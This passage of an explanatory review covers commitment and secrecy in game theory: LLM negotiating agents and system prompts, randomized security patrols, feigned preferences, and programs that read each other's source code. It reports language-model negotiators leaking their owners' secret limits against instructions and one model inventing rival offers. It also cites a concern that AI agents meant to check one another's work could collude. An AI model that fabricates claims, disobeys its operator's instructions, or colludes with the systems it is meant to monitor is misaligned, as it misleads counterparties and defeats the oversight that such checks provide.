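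Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, found more support for the theory in games that resemble quantity competition, where owners did give their agents competitive incentives. In games that resemble price competition, the theory predicts cooperative incentives, but owners did not give them. Agents in those games already cooperated more than the equilibrium predicts, and Potters and Yang suggest that owners may therefore have had little reason to encourage cooperation.

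### System prompts and published specifications

An operator usually instructs a language-model agent through a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation begins. The prompt can contain a fixed rule, such as never paying more than a certain price. Operators normally keep system prompts private, so the rule is hidden and the agent is in the position of Katz's manager. A hidden price limit may still protect a buyer whose agent is too easily persuaded, but it does so by restraining that agent, not by influencing the seller.

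An operator could publish the system prompt, but it would then face an extreme form of the problem that Caillaud and colleagues studied. Renegotiating a manager's contract takes at least a meeting between two people, whereas an operator can rewrite a prompt alone, between messages, without changing the published copy. A published prompt therefore needs the same kind of outside assurance as copyable code.

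Developers also publish general rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how each company wants its models to behave, including how they should treat instructions from operators and users. Anyone who deals with an agent built on one of these models can read its rules in advance. Katz's point about side effects suggests how such a document might work as a commitment even though nobody wrote it for a particular negotiation. If a developer trains its models to be honest because customers want honest models, it won't abandon that policy to get one customer a better price on a car, so the other side may have some reason to believe what the agent says.

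However, the documents do not prove what a model will do, because they describe the developer's aims and training may fall short of them. They also leave many choices to the operator, whose private instructions may matter most in a negotiation. An agent whose published rules require honesty can still have a secret instruction to hold out for a high price, and the other side cannot learn that price from the rules. The other side also cannot always tell which model it is talking to.

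An agent can also reveal its own secret instructions. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. Copies of the same model played buyer and seller, with 100 negotiations per model. The seller's private minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's private maximum was $235,000. When they negotiated in ordinary language, sellers using three of the four models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the three, settled at a median price of $225,000, the seller's minimum, compared with $230,000 for human negotiators in the same scenario.

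These sellers revealed their owner's true limit, which a bargainer normally wants to hide. Revealing the limit might have helped a seller with a tougher instruction. If the owner had told the agent never to go below $234,000, and the agent had revealed that limit and kept to it, a buyer willing to pay $235,000 would still have gained from agreeing. But an agent's own account of its instructions is cheap talk, so the buyer would need some other reason to believe it. The models in this study also made things up. One of them, o4-mini, invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for humans.

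### Whether a language model uses what it knows about the other side

Even a disclosed and binding instruction works only if the agent that reads it changes its behaviour. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability by telling language-model negotiators what the other side wanted, without disclosing instructions, and checking whether this helped them do better.

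The agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery time, model, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these terms, which the researchers drew at random for every trial. An informed agent also received a list that ranked the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, with 100 trials for each condition. A score of 0 means an agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got everything it wanted.

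| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted mainly helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors. The rise in failed deals is hard to interpret because the failure rate in the no-information condition dropped from 13% to 5% when the researchers repeated it in a second experiment.

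The models understood the information but used it poorly in their offers. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. Accuracy for informed buyers passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while accuracy for sellers rose more slowly. A good negotiator gives up something that matters more to the other side and asks for something valuable in return. When these agents made a concession, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities and sometimes did worse on them. If only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least for its concessions.

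Sellers were especially accommodating. When the two sides wanted different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers also made each agent name a concession and a demand before every offer. Among informed pairs, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

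The results come from models that are now well behind the best ones, although the researchers repeated the experiments with a second 2025 model, DeepSeek-R1. If newer agents behave similarly, publishing a tough instruction could work differently than in the two-seller example, where the rival retreats because it has calculated its best reply. A language-model seller might retreat simply because it has learned what the buyer wants, in which case a plain request could work as well as a binding rule. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to show the seller's agent the same demand twice, once as a preference and once as an instruction the buyer's agent cannot break.

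## Security patrols with announced or secret schedules

A guard who walks the same route at the same hour every night is easy to avoid, so a patrol usually needs a random rule, such as watching the north gate on 60% of nights. Researchers model this as a security game. The defender, or leader, has fewer guards than targets and commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker, or follower, watches for a while and then picks one target.

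### Committing to probabilities

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) uses a version of the following game to show what a leader can gain from a random rule. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Top, which gives her 1 more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If she visibly commits to Bottom, he plays Right and she gets 3.

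She can do better still by committing to play each row half the time. The follower then expects 0.5 from either column, and if he breaks the tie in her favour by playing Right, she averages 3.5. She can avoid relying on the tie-break by playing Top 49% of the time, which makes him strictly prefer Right and gives her an average of 3.49. She needs to play Bottom only often enough to keep him on Right, and she earns an extra point whenever she plays Top.

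For this to work, the follower has to know the probabilities but not the action she has drawn. If he saw the action before choosing, he would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and she would average 2.5, which is less than she gets by always playing Bottom. He also can't infer the rule from a single action, because he could see Top once whether she plays it half the time or always. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual justification for assuming that he knows the rule, which is that the defender has to act every day while the attacker can wait and watch, so the defender can build a reputation for a particular mix of actions. A defender that is a computer program could publish its code and keep its random numbers secret, but it would still have to prove that it runs the published code.

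### When visibility costs nothing

Suppose two targets are worth 3 and 1, and the defender has one guard. The attacker gains the value of the target he attacks if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the first target is worth 3 to the attacker and the second is worth 1. If the defender guards the first with probability 3/4 and the second otherwise, the attacker expects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from attacking the first and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from attacking the second. Any other rule would let him expect more. For example, he could take 1 from the second target if she always guarded the first, and he would expect 1.5 from the first if she split her time equally. Publishing the 3/4 rule doesn't hurt the defender, because the attacker expects 0.75 whichever target he chooses. He could also work out the rule from the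 targets' values, so she gains nothing by keeping it secret. But if he can see where the guard is before he attacks, he can choose the other target and average 1.5.

Few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum. An attacker may care about propaganda or the cost of mounting an attack, neither of which matters much to the defender. So Korzhyk and colleagues give each side its own payoffs and require only that, if a target is attacked, covering it helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They ask whether a defender who doesn't know if the attacker is watching should use her Stackelberg strategy or a Nash strategy.

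They prove that every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with a higher payoff than the minimum the defender could hold him to. She could then cover all his favourite targets more heavily while keeping them his favourites, and she would be better off whichever of them he attacked. So a Stackelberg strategy must hold him to the minimum, and in these games every strategy that does so is a Nash strategy. The defender also cannot pick the "wrong" Nash strategy, because any of her Nash strategies forms an equilibrium with any of his.

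The defender may still benefit when the attacker can observe her coverage. If several targets are equally attractive to him, she can adjust the coverage very slightly to steer him to the one she would rather he attacked, but this works only if he notices the adjustment.

The condition fails when a guard has to cover targets together. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

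| | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| **Target 2** | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Targets 3 and 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker never wants targets 3 or 4, but guarding them can help the defender if he can see her rule. She would much rather he attacked target 1 than target 2, and target 1 appeals to him only if the guard is often away from it. When he can see her rule, she covers targets 1 and 2 half the time. Both then offer him 3.5, he attacks target 1, and she gets 9.5. When he can't see it, he expects her to cover targets 1 and 2 all the time, since nothing else needs guarding, so he attacks target 2 and she gets −2. Secretly sending the guard away wouldn't help her, because he would still attack target 2.

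Air marshals have this problem because they fly tours that return them to where they started. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a marshal could in principle travel as a civilian on some flights, but he would have to commit not to intervene in a hijacking, and the hijackers would have to believe that he would keep that commitment.

### The Los Angeles airport patrols

According to Conitzer, Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California was the first to deploy such models, starting in 2007. One of its systems, ARMOR, helped the police at Los Angeles International Airport decide where to set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. Later systems scheduled air marshals, port patrols, fare inspections and patrols against poachers.

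In the airport model, each checkpoint or dog team covers a single target, so the condition holds. Korzhyk and colleagues also show that the defender's best strategy in such games is unique. The police could therefore use the same schedule whether or not anyone was watching.

Korzhyk and colleagues simulated games that break the condition to see how far this reassurance extends. The Stackelberg strategy almost always remained a Nash strategy, but fairly often it did not when the attacker could strike several targets at once. It is harder to measure whether ARMOR deterred anyone. Attacks on airports are rare under any schedule, so a year without one is weak evidence that the system worked.

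### Attackers who see only part of the rule

An attacker who watches for a few days sees a sample of the defender's actions but not the probabilities behind them. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who treats the frequencies he has seen as the leader's true probabilities. Unlike the follower in Bagwell's model, he doesn't know the leader's payoffs, so he has no firm expectation that would lead him to dismiss what he sees.

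This is bad for a leader who uses the ideal rule. In the game with Top and Bottom, suppose she plays each row half the time and the follower watches for an odd number of days. There is a 50% chance that he sees Top on most of them. If he does, he plays Left, and she averages 1.5 instead of 3.5. Her overall average is therefore 2.5. It doesn't improve if he watches for longer, because the chance stays at 50%.

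She can protect herself by playing Top less often. The table shows her average payoff for several rules.

| Days the follower watches | Top 50% of the time | Top 40% | Top 30% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.77 | 2.97 | 3.08 |
| 25 | 2.50 | 3.09 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| 101 | 2.50 | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.20 |

The less the follower sees, the further the leader should stay from the point at which he would switch to Left. If he watches for only five days, even playing Top 30% of the time is slightly worse than always playing Bottom, which gives her a payoff of 3.

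Muthukumar and Sahai show that this weakness is typical of non-zero-sum games in which the ideal rule is random. They also construct rules that keep a small distance from the switching point, and prove that under these rules the leader's payoff approaches the ideal as the follower sees more. In simulated games with five targets, these rules did much better on average than the ideal rule. Muthukumar and Sahai also find that the leader can gain only a little by exploiting the follower's mistakes, and that this possible gain shrinks as the follower observes more.

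In zero-sum games, the leader can keep the ideal rule, because a follower who misjudges it can only harm himself. An attacker who watches the single guard for one night still has an expected payoff of 0.75, whatever he concludes. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, a follower who sees a single action chooses so poorly that the leader's average payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

An attacker may be unable to tell some of the defender's actions apart, however long he watches. For example, he may see uniformed officers but not undercover ones. Conitzer argues that the defender can then build a reputation only for the differences that others can see.

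| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Leader plays b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader plays c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Leader plays d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays *a*, the follower plays B, and she gets 2. If he can learn exactly how often she plays each action, she can commit to *b* and get 6, or mix *a* and *b* equally and get 6.5.

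Now suppose the follower can't tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. The leader's promise to play *b* is no longer credible, because she always gains by secretly playing *a* instead. To make A attractive to the follower, she has to play the less rewarding action *d* half the time and *a* the other half. He mixes A and B equally, which leaves her no reason to switch from *d* to *c*, and she averages 3.5. So she still gains from partial visibility, but much less than from full visibility.

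### When the defender should hide something

Real security forces often use plainclothes officers and unmarked cars, even though announcing the schedule does the defender no harm in the models above. Those models assume that the attacker knows how many guards the defender has and what she wants to protect. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland-Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) reviews reasons for a defender to prefer secrecy or deception, and an important one is that she has private information.

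*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) reports from earlier work that a defender does best to disclose her defences truthfully when the attacker already knows her characteristics, such as her costs and the value of her assets, and when telling the truth costs her less than hiding or lying. If the attacker doesn't know these characteristics, some defenders do better by hiding or misstating their defences, even when telling the truth costs less. For example, a defender with valuable assets may want to appear to have little worth attacking. But if the attacker learns each period's defences at the start of the next, a lie works only once, because he can compare her announcement with what she did and work out which kind of defender she is.

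Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, give the example of a police station that protects districts A, B and C. It has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the rest, and the attacker knows these odds. If he attacks an unguarded district, the police lose 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and he gains the same amount. If he meets a patrol, neither side gains or loses.

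With one unit, the police cover A half the time and B the other half, and lose 6 on average. With two units and an open schedule, they cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. An attack on any district then gains the attacker 1.5 on average, so the police lose 1.5.

Now suppose that on days with two units the police disguise one of them. The attacker always sees one unit and can't tell which kind of day it is. Attacking A or B gets him 6 on a weak day and 0 on a strong day, so he expects 3 on average, compared with at most 2 from C. He therefore attacks A or B, and on strong days both units are waiting there. The police lose nothing on those days and still lose 6 on weak ones.

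Guo and colleagues then change one payoff so that catching the attacker in C is worth 8 to the police. With an open schedule on a strong day, the police can get him to attack C, which gives them an average of 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5. Disguising a unit still gives them 0, because he attacks A or B.

| Police payoff | One unit | Two units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open schedule, original payoffs** | −6 | −1.5 | −3.75 |
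| **Disguised unit, original payoffs** | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| **Open schedule, arrest in C worth 8** | −6 | 0.5 | −2.75 |
| **Disguised unit, arrest in C worth 8** | −6 | 0 | −3 |

Disguise works here because the station really is weak on some days, which leaves the attacker with the same kind of doubt that protected agent B in the deterrence game. If the station always had two units, the attacker would know it, and the police would gain nothing by disguising one.

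Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, hiding resources is at least as good for the defender as an open schedule, however many guards she has. But if the possible numbers of guards are close together, there can be an equilibrium in which hiding them gives her no advantage. They also simulated games with 20 targets and one to eight guards, varying how closely the defender's payoffs mirrored the attacker's. On a scale where 1 means the payoffs are exact opposites, secrecy gave better average results above about 0.93, and commitment did better below that level.

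Guo and colleagues think this partly explains why real forces use both methods, because they consider most security problems close to zero-sum. But the threshold of 0.93 is demanding, and they acknowledge that zero-sum models are only approximations. A police force that values arrests highly might easily fall below it. The comparison also assumes that an attacker facing disguised units can't observe the patrol probabilities. If he could watch for long enough, he might notice that patrols turn up more often than one unit could manage.

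### Attackers who feign their preferences

To choose a good rule, the defender has to predict how the attacker will respond, so she needs to know what he wants. Researchers have designed algorithms that learn this by trying different rules and watching his responses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can easily manipulate such algorithms by responding as if he wanted something else.

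Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, illustrate the problem with a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who enters one of them. Because the prices of wildlife products change, the poacher has one of two equally likely sets of payoffs, and the ranger doesn't know which.

| | Area 1, patrolled | Area 1, unpatrolled | Area 2, patrolled | Area 2, unpatrolled |
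|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranger** | 1 | −1 | 0.99 | −1 |
| **Poacher who prefers area 1** | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| **Poacher with no preference** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Against a poacher who prefers area 1, the ranger should patrol it 3/4 of the time. His expected payoff is then 0 in either area, and hers is 0.5 if he enters area 1. Against a poacher with no preference, she should patrol each area half the time, which gives her an expected payoff of 0. A poacher who prefers area 1 therefore has a reason to behave as if he had no preference. If he does, she patrols area 1 only half the time, and when he enters it, his expected payoff rises from 0 to 1 while hers falls from 0.5 to 0.

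The ranger can deter this deception by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time when the poacher behaves as if he had no preference. A poacher who really has no preference then chooses area 2, which lowers her payoff by about 0.005. A poacher who is pretending must also choose area 2, where he expects a loss, so he does better to behave honestly. Her payoff averages 0.2475 over the two kinds of poacher, compared with 0 if she ignores the deception and 0.25 if every poacher were honest.

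The remedy works only if the poacher keeps up the pretence to the end. If he could imitate someone with no preference while she was learning and then enter area 1 anyway, his expected payoff would still be about 1. Gan and colleagues also prove that finding the leader's best policy, or even a rough approximation of it, becomes computationally intractable as the number of possible follower types grows.

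A follower who can feign any preferences has still more power. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, study games in which the players move in turn and the leader commits to her actions without randomising. They find that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least as much as she could guarantee herself whatever the follower did. The leader may therefore lose everything she would otherwise have gained by committing. Chen and colleagues compare this to online shopping, where platforms learn what each customer will pay and some customers change credit cards to mislead them.

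The leader can also benefit from being misled. Gan and colleagues give a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If the leader knows the follower's true preferences, both defect. If the follower convincingly behaves as though he prefers cooperating with a cooperator, she commits to cooperate and each loses only 1. He must then actually cooperate, because she would not commit to cooperating if she expected him to defect at the last moment.

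## Programs that read each other's source code

Conditional rules can fail to determine an outcome, or can contradict each other. If A and B each commit to do whatever the other does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their rules. In an example from *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, two shops both advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, and no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Both problems disappear if each rule responds to the other side's rule instead of its final action, and specifies a definite response to every rule the other side could use. Computer programs are well suited to this because one program can take the text of another as its input.

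### A program that cooperates with its own copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied what researchers now call a program game. Each player submits a program, and every program can read the text of all the programs, including its own. The programs then choose actions in an ordinary game, and the players receive that game's payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

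Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If B submits anything else, the texts no longer match and A's program defects. B then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so B is worse off either way. The same holds for A, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

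The usual argument for defecting does not apply to the choice of programs, because B's action depends on which program A submits. A cannot switch to a defecting program and still have B cooperate.

This cooperation breaks down easily. Suppose B's programmer adds a blank space at the end of a line, which doesn't change how the program works. Each program now finds that the other's text differs from its own, so both defect and each player gets 1. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that the same thing happens if one program is in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Programmers could add a list of other acceptable texts, but they would have to examine each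 one in advance, and their programs would still defect against any text not on the list.

### Cooperating because of a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. It can't run the other program to find out, because that program may run it in turn, and the two would never finish. Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

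When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. This outcome is harder to predict, because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's being settled first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After about five minutes of discussion, roughly 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

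The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can prove that if it can prove some statement, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Critch shows why this is surprising with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The claim that the hypothesis is true if the system can prove it seems safe, but a system that could prove this claim could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

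Now take two FairBots, written differently but with the same rules of proof.

1. If there is a proof that program 2 cooperates, program 1 will find it and cooperate. This follows directly from program 1's code.
2. If there is a proof that program 1 cooperates, program 2 will find it and cooperate.
3. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof about each of them. So if "both cooperate" is provable, then both do cooperate.
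4. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code, so the proof system can reproduce it. The system can therefore prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both cooperate. Each program finds a proof and cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs can even use different rules of proof, as long as the rules have enough in common.

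Critch and colleagues explain where the proof comes from with a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, both programs will cooperate." Suppose there were a proof of this sentence. The system could check the proof, so it could also prove that the sentence is provable. From these two results, it could prove that both programs cooperate, and the programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if the sentence is provable, both programs cooperate. That is what the sentence states, so we have proved it. The sentence is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

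In these arguments, the programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs with a limited number of characters, and showed that FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. With a limit of only 10 characters, a program can't even prove that an opponent that always defects will defect. The time needed to search through every possible text also grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs start by checking the known proof that they cooperate, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

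A program's default when it finds no proof also matters. Critch and colleagues examine a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. The earlier argument applies with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

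Critch and colleagues see a lesson here for human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they become transparent to each other, each may foresee the other's defection and therefore defect too. An organisation that expects to reveal its inner workings should first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other side will.

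FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 2 when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this weakness. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Critch and colleagues suggest that this harshness may serve a purpose, because driving out unconditional cooperators would also make it harder for unconditional defectors to survive.

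### Running the other program

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way for programs to run each other without going on forever. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it gives its own source code to the other program as input, runs that program, and copies the resulting action.

When two such programs meet, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on. At each step, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running anything. The chain ends after 19 nested runs on average, and the probability that it never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both players' programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move,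 though here the programs simulate the earlier rounds instead of playing them.

The 5% chance that A's program cooperates outright also benefits defectors. If B's program always defects, B gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, which is still less than the 2 that B gets by cooperating. With these payoffs, B does better by cooperating as long as the probability of outright cooperation is below 1/2. B's program also can't cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game, because it reads the same text in both.

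*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs using these two repairs cooperate with each other, even though the repairs work very differently. The simulation-based program cooperates whenever FairBot does. A proof that the simulation-based program cooperates would therefore lead FairBot to cooperate, and the simulation-based program would then cooperate too, so Löb's theorem applies again. The table shows A's payoff for each combination when the simulation-based program cooperates outright 5% of the time.

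| A's program | B matches copies | B is FairBot | B simulates | B always cooperates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matches copies** | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Simulates** | 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

Before cooperating, PrudentBot requires a proof that the other program defects against an unconditional defector, but the simulation-based program does so only 95% of the time. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot slightly, so that it accepts a high enough probability of defection instead. If the threshold is above 95%, PrudentBot defects, and the simulation-based program then cooperates only 5% of the time.

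### Many stable outcomes, good and bad

The cooperative programs above all aim at the same outcome, but many games have several outcomes that the players might aim for. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, which shows that visible programs can make a very wide range of these outcomes stable. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

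To prove this, Tennenholtz has all the players submit the same text, which lists what each player should do and how the others should punish any player who deviates. If one player submits a different text, the other programs detect this and carry out the punishment for that player.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst that one player can do to the other is defect, which leaves the other with 1. Any outcome that gives both players at least 1 can therefore be stable, including these:

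| A cooperates | B cooperates | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 100% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The second row is unfair to A, but A would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If B's program defects no matter what it reads, A can do no better than to submit a program that does the same.

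An outcome that is good for the players may be bad for everyone else. In the earlier example of two sellers, each owner earns 400 if both agents maximise profit. Suppose each owner submits a program that produces 15 units if it reads a copy of itself and 20 otherwise. Both now earn 450, and neither can earn more than 400 by submitting a different program, but customers pay 70 instead of 60. Duclaux and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work, since their cooperation could be collusion.

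Reading each other's code doesn't help the programs agree on an outcome. Suppose A submits the text for the outcome that gives A 2.4, while B submits the text for the outcome that gives B 2.4. Each program reads the other perfectly, finds that their texts differ, and punishes the other, so both players get 1. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research on program games has focused on their equilibria and has not studied failures to coordinate on one.

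*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* proves a folk theorem for two players that allows still more outcomes, because it lets the players' commitments randomise jointly. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm gets 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. If they randomise separately, the best equal result is about 2.78 each on average, when each enters with probability 5/9. If a fair lottery decided which firm enters, they would average 5 each.

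Neither firm has to trust the other to run the lottery. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and the commitments add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. One firm enters if the result is below 0.5, and otherwise the other enters. If either firm picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other firm submits. If a firm submits a different plan, its rival enters, so the firm that deviated gets at most 1. The commitments are voluntary, since each firm could play without one. But according to the paper, the players need substantial coordination to do better than mutual punishment.

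### Simulation with three or more players

Tennenholtz's theorem covers any number of players, but it relies on programs checking that their source code is identical. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked how much of the theorem still holds when programs run each other instead.

Oesterheld's original method already fails with three players. Each program has two others to run, and each of those has two more, so the number of runs can grow without limit. If each program has a 5% chance of stopping, the calculation has only about a 5% chance of finishing.

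A program could run just one of the others, chosen at random, but this doesn't always work either. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 each, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, or the reverse. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6.

If only player 2 defects, it gets 11. A penalty from player 1 reduces this to 8, which is still more than 6, so player 3 has to defect as well to bring player 2 down to 5. But then players 2 and 3 are both defecting. If player 1's program runs only player 2's program and finds that it defects, it can't determine whether player 2 is the original defector or is punishing player 3. If player 1 then penalises the wrong player, the original defector gets 11.

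Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.08, and the programs have agreed on a threshold of 0.1. Two numbers come before 0.08, the first number below the threshold, so each program acts as if two rounds had already taken place. It works out the first round by running all the programs on the list from 0.08 onwards, and the second by running them on the list from 0.35 onwards, then responds to both. The process has to end because each run starts further down the list. Player 1 can also see who defected first.

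With a shared list, such programs can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without a shared list, a modified version can still sustain cooperation in the three-player example, but Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Revealing private information on conditions

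The players in these games know each other's payoffs, so they have no private facts to reveal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives an example in which the choice of program conveys information. A prize is in one of three places. Two players start at different places, and each knows only whether the prize is at its own. Each gets 1 if both go to the prize. Without communication, each can expect at most 2/3 in equilibrium.

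Suppose a player who sees the prize submits a program that stays put. A player who doesn't see it submits a program that joins the other player if that player's program stays put, and otherwise goes to the third place. Both players then always find the prize. This is easy because neither player could use the information against the other.

DiGiovanni and Clifton consider programs that reveal private facts only to programs that will not exploit them. To see why this condition matters, suppose A and B dispute 100 points. B offers A a share, and A either accepts it or fights. If they fight, each side loses 10 points and the winner gets all 100. A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and only A knows which. A fight therefore gives a strong A 70 points on average and a weak A 30.

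B could offer 70, which A would always accept, and keep 30. But B does better on average by offering 30. A accepts if it is weak, leaving B with 70, and fights if it is strong, leaving B with an average of 10. B's overall average is 40, and the two sides fight half the time.

If A is strong, it might avoid the fight by proving its strength. But suppose the proof would also show B where A's defences are weak, reducing A's chance of winning to 50%. B would then expect 40 from attacking but keep only 30 if it offered 70, so it would attack. A would expect 40 instead of 70, so it keeps its strength secret. A promise from B not to attack wouldn't change this, because the promise isn't binding.

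A's program can solve this by checking B's program first and handing over the proof only if B's program would respond by offering 80. If B submits such a program, a strong A gets 80 instead of 70 and B gets 20 instead of 10. If B's program would attack, it never receives the proof, and B gets the 10 it expects from an ordinary fight. A weak A has no proof to offer and still gets 30.

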